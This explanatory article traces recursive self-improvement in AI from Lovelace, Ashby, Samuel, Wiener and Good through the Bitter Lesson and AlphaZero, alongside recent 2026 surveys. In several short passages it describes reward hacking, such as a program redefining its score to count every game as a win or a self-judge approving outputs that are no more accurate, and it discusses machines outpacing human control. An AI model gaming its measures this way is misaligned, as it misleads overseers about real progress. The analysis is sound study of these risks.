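# Self-improving AI agents and the expectation that they will surpass their designers

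## What does it mean for an AI system to improve beyond its designers?

A self-improving AI agent is a computer system that helps produce better versions of itself. It may practise a task, rewrite the software around it, or do part of the research for its successor. Since the 1950s, researchers have expected that machines able to learn would eventually do things their designers could neither program nor foresee, and might then apply the same abilities to their own design. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this idea stayed abstract for most of its history. In his view, current AI's skills in programming, mathematics and research have made it plausible, and AI companies are starting to pursue it.

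"Improving beyond the designers" can mean several things, however, and people who disagree about self-improvement often have different ones in mind.

### A program that learns a board game

Suppose a programmer who is only a moderate player of a board game wants a computer to play it well. She writes a program that contains the rules, a method for choosing moves, and a routine that changes those choices based on experience. She is the *designer*, meaning the person or people who write a system's code, choose its training and set its objective. For a large AI model, the designer is a big team.

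Her program is an *agent*, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, observes the results and acts again. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make the same distinction for language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. A language model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory instead of answering once and stopping. An agent's *objective* is its goal in a form that a machine can score. Her program gets one point for a win and none for a loss.

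At first the program plays badly. It improves through *reinforcement learning*, training in which a system tries actions and the training code adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. After each game, the code adjusts the program's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine which move it prefers in a given position, to make the winner's moves slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. Nobody explains to the program why a move was good. The designer doesn't need to find it strong opponents either, because it can learn by *self-play*, playing against copies of itself that improve as it does.

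If she used a language model as the player, she would also need a *scaffold*, the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model that make it work as an agent. The scaffold would show the model the position, let it call a search routine and keep notes on past games.

A self-improving system also needs a *verifier* to determine whether a change was an improvement. The verifier may be a test suite, a proof checker, a score or a person. Board games have an excellent verifier built in, because the rules determine who has won, but a program that writes essays has nothing comparable.

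Learning itself has a standard definition, which Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, take from a 1997 work by Mitchell. A program learns from experience *E*, at tasks *T* and by performance measure *P*, if its performance on *T*, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. For the board game, *E* is the record of past games, *T* is playing, and *P* might be the share of games won. They then write learning as

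*h* = *A*(*B*, *E*)

where *A* is the learning system and *h* is the policy it arrives at, in this case a rule for choosing moves. *B* is the inductive bias: the preferences that decide between policies when several fit the same experience. The program might, for instance, assume that a pattern that works in one corner of the board works in the other corners too. In conventional machine learning *E* grows while *B* stays as the designer left it. *Meta-learning* is learning that changes how the system learns, not only what it does, so it reaches *B* as well. Pu and colleagues add a further layer, an update function *U* that revises *B*, and they speak of recursive self-improvement only where the system can revise *U* too.

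### Four claims that people run together

Saying that an AI system has improved beyond its designer can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. The system may beat its designer, win by methods she had never considered, or become better at learning. Each improved version may also be better than the previous one at producing the next.

Outperforming its designers is the least demanding sense in which a system can improve beyond them. A pocket calculator is better than its designers at long division, and a game program can beat its author by calculation without having learned anything. A program can also become far stronger than its first version and still lose to its author. A claim that a system "improved" therefore needs a stated comparison, either with people or with the system's earlier version.

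A score cannot show that the program found a new method, so somebody has to compare its games with what players already knew. An experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates getting faster from reaching something new. Lu's test agent, an explicit search procedure with no neural network, repaired small logic programs with eight inputs. When it proposed candidates blindly, it needed 1,094 verifier calls on average to find a correct repair. The average fell to 10.42 when the verifier returned an input on which the candidate had failed and the agent used this to skip other candidates. Yet both versions could solve exactly the same 2,187 problems. Restricting which parts of the program the agent could edit did change the number of solvable problems. An agent allowed to edit only the lowest layer could solve 81 of them. Similarly, any startling strategy that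 the board-game designer's program discovers was legal from the start, so she had permitted it without knowing it was there.

An AI system can also get better at learning. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes capability-level updates, which change the components that carry out a task, from meta-level updates, which change the mechanism of improvement and keep that change for later rounds. Suppose the game program starts practising the endings it loses most often instead of whole games chosen at random. If it keeps doing this and learns more from every later thousand games, it has improved its learning procedure. Being able to edit the procedure is little evidence of improvement, because an edit may make the procedure worse.

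Even a better learning procedure may not make the program better at finding the next one. The program could find one good practice schedule and never find another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, propose a *swap test* to check whether the method of improvement has itself improved. In the board game, the improvement procedures from an early and a late version of the program would each train an identical copy of a beginner with the same budget of practice. If the late procedure's pupil plays better, the method has improved, whatever happened to the original player. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires that the improved improver be able to improve itself. Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat *compounding*, in which each better improver brings larger gains than the last, as a further claim that would take a series of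 swap tests to support.

Researchers seldom run such tests. In the same paper, Chen and his co-authors coded 114 studies, of which 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes, and 22% checked the outcome of two or more reruns of the whole loop. Twenty-six claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 offered some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget. The missing evidence doesn't show that the gains were absent, and the sample excludes whatever companies keep private. Still, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in a paper's title doesn't guarantee that anyone measured whether the system became better at improving itself.

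### What the system can change and what people keep fixed

An AI system has several parts that it, or another AI system, might change. Around them sit other things that people usually hold still.

| Part | In the board-game program | In a language-model agent | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A move, reconsidered before playing | A draft answer, revised | Open to change |
| Scaffold | Search routine, notes on past games | Prompts, tools, memory, control code | Open to change |
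| Weights | Numbers that rank the moves | The model's parameters | Open to change through training |
| Training method | Choice of practice games, size of each adjustment | Data selection, reward code, learning algorithm | Sometimes open to change |
| Hardware | The computer | Chips and data centres | Open in principle, slow in practice |
| Objective | Winning | The goal the developer sets | Fixed by people |
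| Tests | Matches against set opponents | Benchmarks, test suites, human review | Usually fixed by people |
| Compute budget | Hours of practice | Processor time for training and experiments | Fixed by people |

The parts differ in how long a change lasts, and only a lasting change can help produce a later version. An extra minute of computation may produce a better move in one game and leave the program unchanged for the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between methods that alter the model's state while an AI system is in use and methods that spend more computation on a single problem, which typically leave nothing behind.

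An agent can edit a prompt or scaffold code and test the result with little compute, whereas testing a proposal about how to train a language model takes a full training run, as *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes. This difference probably explains some of the order in which researchers have proceeded. According to *Dalek* (2026), the target of improvement has moved from prompts to workflows and scaffold code, and then to the code of the optimizer, the routine that does the improving. Agents that rewrite their own code belong to this line of work.

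Keeping the objective and the tests fixed prevents a system from raising its score by changing them. If the board-game program could edit the scoring rule, its quickest route to a perfect record would be to count every game as a win. This would be an extreme case of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. Milder cases occur when a system supplies its own judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers did not change. The compute budget should also be fixed, because a program that practises ten times as long may play better without having a better method.

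Chen, Wang and Qu build their survey around this boundary. *Bounded self-refinement*, in their terms, improves a system against a fixed external evaluator. *Open-ended* recursive self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. They place nearly all of their 1,250 papers on the bounded side, typically with an automatic signal guiding the changes and people auditing the outcome. Their sample favours recent work, and they sorted the papers largely by keyword rules, so the exact proportions matter less than the imbalance. Their classification also takes the objective as given. A loop can run without any human reviewer and still pursue a goal that a person wrote.

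### Competing definitions of recursive self-improvement

AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times) reports that some companies count any feedback from AI that goes into improving models, while others mean AI that works fully autonomously to improve them.

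Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term very broadly, to cover everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. It includes both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. On a broad reading, the process is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

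Others apply a much stricter standard. In Der Spiegel (2026), the researcher Zitong Yang argues that today's AI is not yet capable of genuine recursive self-improvement, because humans still decide which part of the code it should improve and it is not good enough at evaluating its own results. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Forethought and Yang could therefore agree on the facts about a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people choose the experiments, but disagree about whether this counts as self-improvement.

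Writers also disagree about what counts as "self" in self-improvement. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls recursive self-improvement "easy" when an AI creates a successor and "hard" when it modifies itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that no single program has to rewrite its own code, since agents, people, automated evaluators and computers can form the loop together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise treats the whole research system, including people, as the thing that improves. This wider view seems more useful for judging whether progress leads to further progress, because a model that helps build a better successor affects the pace of research as much as one that improves itself by the same amount.

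Some researchers prefer a scale to a yes-or-no definition. Scientists in China proposed one with five levels in September 2026, in a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* People lead most of the development at the lower levels, and AI systems take over more of it at the higher ones. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, describes the scale as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. It places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. Such a scale allows for partial automation, but it classifies the kind of work a system does without measuring how much better the results are.

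The competing definitions tend to merge two questions: how much of the research AI does, and whether that research makes AI better at doing more of it. AI could take over every research task yet produce successors no better at research than itself, while human researchers could find that each model speeds up their work on the next. An older usage, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about the second question. It requires the improvement to expand the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task.

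*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement in which each new version of a system is better than the last at producing the next one, whether or not people are involved. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until AI far exceeds human ability. I. J. Good raised this possibility in 1965, when he wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine".

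## Why did early researchers expect machines to outdo their designers?

Good's 1965 paper followed fifteen years of argument about whether a machine can do anything its designer did not put into it. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace had raised this doubt in 1843, in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On a strong reading, this means a machine can save its designer labour but can never go beyond what the designer understands.

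In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's claim that a computing machine cannot originate anything. He replied first that computers often surprised him. People who know a set of instructions tend to assume that they also know everything that follows from it, but working out the consequences takes effort that a programmer may never have made. Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, though, since a programming mistake is surprising too.

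His second reply was that instead of trying to program an adult mind, researchers could write a much simpler "child machine" and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. They would test how well one child machine learned, then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. A child machine is still consistent with the literal wording of Lovelace's remark, because somebody orders it to learn. But the designer now "knows how to order" only the learning procedure, and the machine may acquire knowledge that the designer lacks. Turing went further a year later, in a lecture quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), saying that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

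The objection survived as a cliché of early computing conferences, that computers never depart from their programs unless they malfunction. Good (1962) recalled the cliché in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, but thought it was becoming less convincing because programs had found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by treating the triangle and its mirror image as two congruent triangles. The proof was new to the programmers, but the Greek geometer Pappus had known it in antiquity.

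### Ashby's chess player

Shannon (1950) wrote in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* that a chess program might well defeat its designer, even though its main weakness, in his view, was that it could not learn from its mistakes.

In 1952, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, published a paper titled *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* He wrote "outplay" rather than "beat" because a machine that examines more moves than its designer can beat him by applying his own ideas about chess faster. To exclude such victories, Ashby did not allow the machine to look further ahead than the designer. If it still won, it must have had a better strategy, and Ashby could then ask where that strategy had come from.

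His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. A designer who writes the whole strategy himself can put in only what he knows.
2. He can instead let a random source propose changes to the way the machine plays. The source needs no knowledge of chess, and most of its proposals will be bad.
3. The machine plays games with each variation. The results depend on the rules and the opponents, so they contain information that the designer did not supply.
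4. The machine keeps the variations that do well and drops the rest.
5. After enough games, it may hold a strategy better than any the designer knew.

Ashby was arguing against the old claim that a well-designed thing must come from a designer with at least as much design in him. The editor of a later book of Ashby's papers summarizes his reply as saying that the true designer of a machine that outdoes its builder is the combination of the builder and the environment that sends the machine information.

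In 1956 Ashby extended the idea to problems in general. His *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* starts from the claim that solving a problem means selecting an answer from a set of possible ones. Producing the possible answers is easy. He calculated that a short trigonometric equation takes 73 binary digits to write down, and that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce it more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length, which a mathematician, unlike the air, would reject.

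He argued that selection can be amplified in the way that power can. A stoker who shovels coal into a furnace uses a little energy to release a lot, and a designer can likewise use a small selection to set up a process that makes a much larger one. Picking one item out of *N* equally likely items takes log₂ *N* bits. Suppose a man chooses which of two plumbers to telephone, a selection of one bit. His secretary then has to find that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

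Ashby had also built a machine that worked on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components, each with a needle, and the boxes disturbed one another. When the needles left their central positions, the machine kept changing its internal settings until the needles returned. The settings came from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, and he did not know beforehand which would work.

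### What the designer still has to supply

The designer of an intelligence amplifier must still supply the verifier, the test of what counts as a solution. Ashby imagined asking a machine for a way to organise society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. The machine would judge arrangements only by these conditions, so it would accept any that met them, including ones its designer would have hated but had not thought to exclude.

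The designer also has to supply the range of things the machine can try and a source of information about which ones work. In the telephone example, the secretary can make a 15.6-bit selection only because somebody compiled the directory. Without it, she would have to call numbers until a plumber answered. Amplified selection uses information that already exists or that the machine gathers through trials, which take time.

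Ashby thought the most serious objection was the time needed, and he spent about half of the 1956 paper on it. His theorem proves only that if the machine settles into a lasting state, that state is a solution. It doesn't show how soon this happens. Suppose a problem has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values. If the machine has to test every combination, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and no conceivable computer could finish. But if it can settle each component separately, it needs at most 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second.

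Most real problems probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and Ashby listed features that make a search shorter. The machine can work on a fast model instead of the real system, use past knowledge, and exploit continuity, where small changes in a design have small effects. Chess lacks much of this continuity, since moving a rook by one square may transform a position. Ashby had used chess as his own example four years earlier, but he now warned that it could be a misleading test for a mechanical brain. His argument establishes that a machine can find a strategy its designer lacked. Whether it finds one in a useful amount of time depends on the problem, and often on how much of the problem's structure the designer has built into the machine.

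### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had a working example by 1959. In his spare time, he had been writing programs that learned to play checkers (draughts), and he described them in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

The program chose a move by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. It assumed that it would pick the branch with the highest score and that its opponent would pick the lowest. Near the end of the game it could sometimes see a win, but usually it had to estimate how good a position was from a weighted sum:

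score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* measured a feature of the board, such as how freely one side could move compared with the other, and each *w* was the weight of that feature. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. The program determined the weights, including whether each feature should count for or against a position, and it replaced features that seemed useless with others from the list.

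The program learned the weights by comparing its estimates with later, better ones. Suppose it scored a position at +4 and, a move later, looked ahead again and arrived at +10. The first estimate was probably too low, so the features that had counted in favour of the position deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. The later score was more reliable because it came from looking further ahead, so it depended less on the quality of the scoring formula.

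Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed the weights in its scoring formula after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the search had got stuck on a formula that no small change would improve.

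Alpha played extremely badly at the start of its first series of 28 games. Between the 15th and 21st games, some fairly good amateurs tried the program and found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. But its learning was erratic. The program had been rewarding itself when its opponents blundered, and it gave new features too much weight on too little evidence. After Samuel corrected these and other faults, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games against Beta, lost four and drew six. Beta used an earlier formula, so these results don't show how well Alpha would play against people. Samuel did claim that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who had written the program.

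Samuel also tested a simpler method, rote learning, in which the program stored positions along with their scores. When it looked three moves ahead and reached a position whose stored score also came from looking three moves ahead, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings well but was only a better-than-average novice overall. The program that adjusted its weights played weak openings but a good middle game, and after 28 games it still could not use two kings to beat a lone king in a double corner. Neither program was close to the best human players, and even the improved program in Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* could not outplay checkers masters.

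Whether the program passed Ashby's test depends on where its advantage over Samuel came from. Some of it may have come from calculation, because the program looked at least three moves ahead and followed exchanges of pieces for up to twenty, further than many people can. But Alpha was already calculating this way when it played extremely badly, and its later improvement came mainly from the weights, which Samuel had not known.

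He had fixed two other things himself. The first was the sign of the piece advantage, so that the program treated having more pieces than its opponent as good. With the sign reversed, it would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose every piece. Keeping this term fixed also prevented an early form of reward hacking. The program was learning to make its present estimate agree with a later one, and Samuel noted that it could have done this perfectly by using only quantities that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. The second was the list of features. He wanted the program to invent its own but had found no satisfactory way to do this.

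Samuel concluded that learning programs could already greatly outperform an average person and might eventually become economical to use on real-life problems. Later game-playing systems also learned their own features.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, drew a more worrying conclusion from the checkers program. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. He rejected the view that only what has been put into a machine can come out of it. He wrote that checkers programs that could defeat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours had escaped their makers' completely effective control.

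Wiener argued that machines could be dangerous just by being faster than people, even if they were no more intelligent. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Learning adds to the problem because the designer no longer knows many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions, and so may not realise there is a reason to intervene.

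Wiener added a second problem, that the goal put into the machine may not be the one people have in mind. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he realized he should have stopped it six months earlier. His more serious example was a machine that decides when to launch missiles. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under the rules even though the country did not survive.

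Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will and, malfunctions aside, puts out nothing "which has not been put in". Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

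Samuel's position was consistent, even though his own program had learned to beat him. He accepted that a program can play better than its author, but denied that it can want something its author did not. The checkers program supports that denial. It learned its own weights, but it played for a piece advantage because Samuel had programmed it to.

Much of Samuel's reply therefore misses Wiener's argument, which does not require machines to have a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. Wiener did mention genies, but he chose stories in which magic grants wishes too literally. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people. The trouble could also arise in Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can fail to foresee a machine's plans even when every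 rule used to derive them comes from the programmer.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about control. Samuel traced the machine's behaviour back to the programmer's instructions and saw no independent agent to fear. Wiener asked whether the programmer could predict the behaviour, or at least notice and stop it in time. Knowing where the behaviour comes from doesn't settle Wiener's question, which depends on how fast the machine is, how well people understand it and how much it can affect before they step in. Wiener went further when he compared machines to slaves and held that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Samuel's checkers program doesn't support this claim, since it became much better at the game without becoming any less obedient.

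Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), his comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, he called Wiener's later fears almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". By then he could say that the disasters Wiener feared had not happened. He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener, later one of the most prominent people to worry about computers, had been complacent because he wrongly assumed that they would always remain far simpler than brains.

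### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Ashby, Samuel and Wiener wrote about machines that improve at tasks people give them. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered what would happen if the task were designing machines. In a 1962 essay, he suggested that researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby and, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen by 1978.

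The best-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
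4. **Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion.** *(This does not follow without a further assumption.)*
5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is fairly secure, but it requires an assumption that the definition doesn't include. Good compared the machine with any one person, whereas large organisations design computers. If the machine is also better than those organisations, it can probably improve on their best work, including itself.

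The fourth step needs an assumption about how hard each new design is. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. If better designs become harder to find, the next gain might be 5 points, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but none reaches 120. The gains could also stay the same size while each takes twice as long as the last. In both cases the first three steps hold and there is no explosion. An explosion requires the machines' design ability to grow quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work.

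Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he had been less certain in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and called it only "odds on" that it did not. A note by the book's editor at the end of the essay added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later treated the missing assumption as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

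## Why would learning from experience go further than human design?

Samuel's checkers program could not use any feature of the board that he had left off his list. A machine that surpasses people at design, as Good imagined, would have to overcome this kind of limit, because people cannot give it knowledge they don't have. The technical case for expecting machines to do so is that learning systems keep improving with more computing power, while built-in human knowledge helps only up to a point.

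### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay, drew a general rule from 70 years of AI research. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. His argument has four steps:

1. AI researchers often build their own knowledge of a task into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
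3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more and more computation to search and learning.

*Search* here means trying out many possibilities before choosing one, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. The last two steps have an economic explanation. The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. During a project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result. Over twenty years she gets vastly more computation, and methods that can use all of it overtake the others.

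Suppose a hand-designed program scores 60 on some test and gains one point each time its computing power doubles, while a learning program scores 30 and gains five points per doubling. The hand-designed program stays ahead for seven doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, the learning program catches up after about 15 years and stays ahead from then on.

Sutton's best-known example is the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It won by searching very deeply, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges.

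Sutton picked these cases himself, and he did not count the projects in which built-in knowledge kept helping. The chess example also supports him less than it seems to. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, judged positions by features that grandmasters had handcrafted, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) point out in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It combined this knowledge with search and relied little on learning. A cleaner test would match a program that knows only the rules against programs that also have human knowledge.

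### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built such a program for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Its earlier program, AlphaGo, had learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

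AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position and returns two things. One is a probability *p* for each possible move, and the other is a value *v*, an estimate of who will win. The weights start out random, so at first both are worthless. Training then repeats this loop:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At every position along the way it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that this move has led to so far, and *U* is a bonus for exploring: *U* = *c* × *p* × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move), where *c* is a constant. The bonus favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has hardly tried.
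2. **Play.** The share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, *π*. The program uses these to choose its move, and it plays both sides until the game ends.
3. **Score.** The rules determine the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1.
4. **Learn.** The training code adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. This pulls the value towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards those that the search produced.
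5. **Replace.** The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network alone. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. The search follows A, finds that A loses a group of stones, and makes 75% of its visits to B. The network then learns to rate B higher, so the next search starts from better guesses and can look for even better moves. The actual game results keep the process from reinforcing its own mistakes.

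AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. Master had the same learning algorithm and type of network, but it had started from human games and used handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. This match nearly isolates the effect of human knowledge, although it can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features.

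Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to predict the moves of human experts. It played better than the self-taught player at first, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The imitating network remained better at predicting human moves, even though it was the weaker player.

Ashby asked in 1952 whether a machine could outplay its designer without looking further ahead. AlphaGo Zero's network can play without search by choosing the move it rates highest. In DeepMind's tournament between programs, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time, so much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. But the network alone was only 89 points below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search. Self-play had given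 the network a good strategy as well as a fast way of examining moves.

AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the grid of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. They also tuned the settings of the search. The program learned everything else about which moves are good. It discovered the standard corner sequences that professionals play and later preferred variations that nobody had known. It also learned in a different order from people. Ladders, long chains of captures that can cross the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

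### AlphaZero

A method that worked only for Go might succeed because of some peculiarity of the game. In December 2017, DeepMind applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero no longer used the symmetries of the Go board, and it used the same settings for all three games except for the amount of random exploration. For each of the three, it played a 100-game match against a leading program, with a minute per move.

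| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero's chess match against Stockfish tested learning against human design, which Deep Blue's match could not do. Stockfish had handcrafted features, a carefully tuned opening library and search techniques developed over decades. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. AlphaZero therefore won by making better choices about which positions to examine and judging them more accurately. However, the two programs ran on such different hardware that the match can't be considered equal in computing power.

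People could learn some of what AlphaZero had found. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach it to chess grandmasters. They searched the network's internal numbers for patterns, which they called concepts, that distinguished the line AlphaZero chose from a worse one. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the new puzzles. Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result suggests that AlphaZero had found ideas about chess that experts didn't know but could understand.

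### How much human design remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning had moved human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. Even in image-recognition networks, a standard example of learning replacing design, people designed the first layers so that the network would recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also design the rest of the network, assemble the training data and write the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

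He also argued that learning without built-in knowledge is wasteful. A network may need millions of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful, and a computer in a self-driving car uses about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. He added that chips were no longer improving as fast as Sutton's argument required. AlphaZero, an example of such waste, played 44 million games of chess against itself during training, and DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate them.

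AlphaZero also partly answers this objection. Its type of network suits chess less well than Go, because what a chess piece can do may depend on where it stands and a queen can cross the board in one move, yet the method worked for chess too. When Silver and colleagues replaced the board-shaped encoding of chess moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result almost the same. People used ingenuity to design AlphaZero, but the same design worked for three games, whereas much of the work in Stockfish is useful only for chess.

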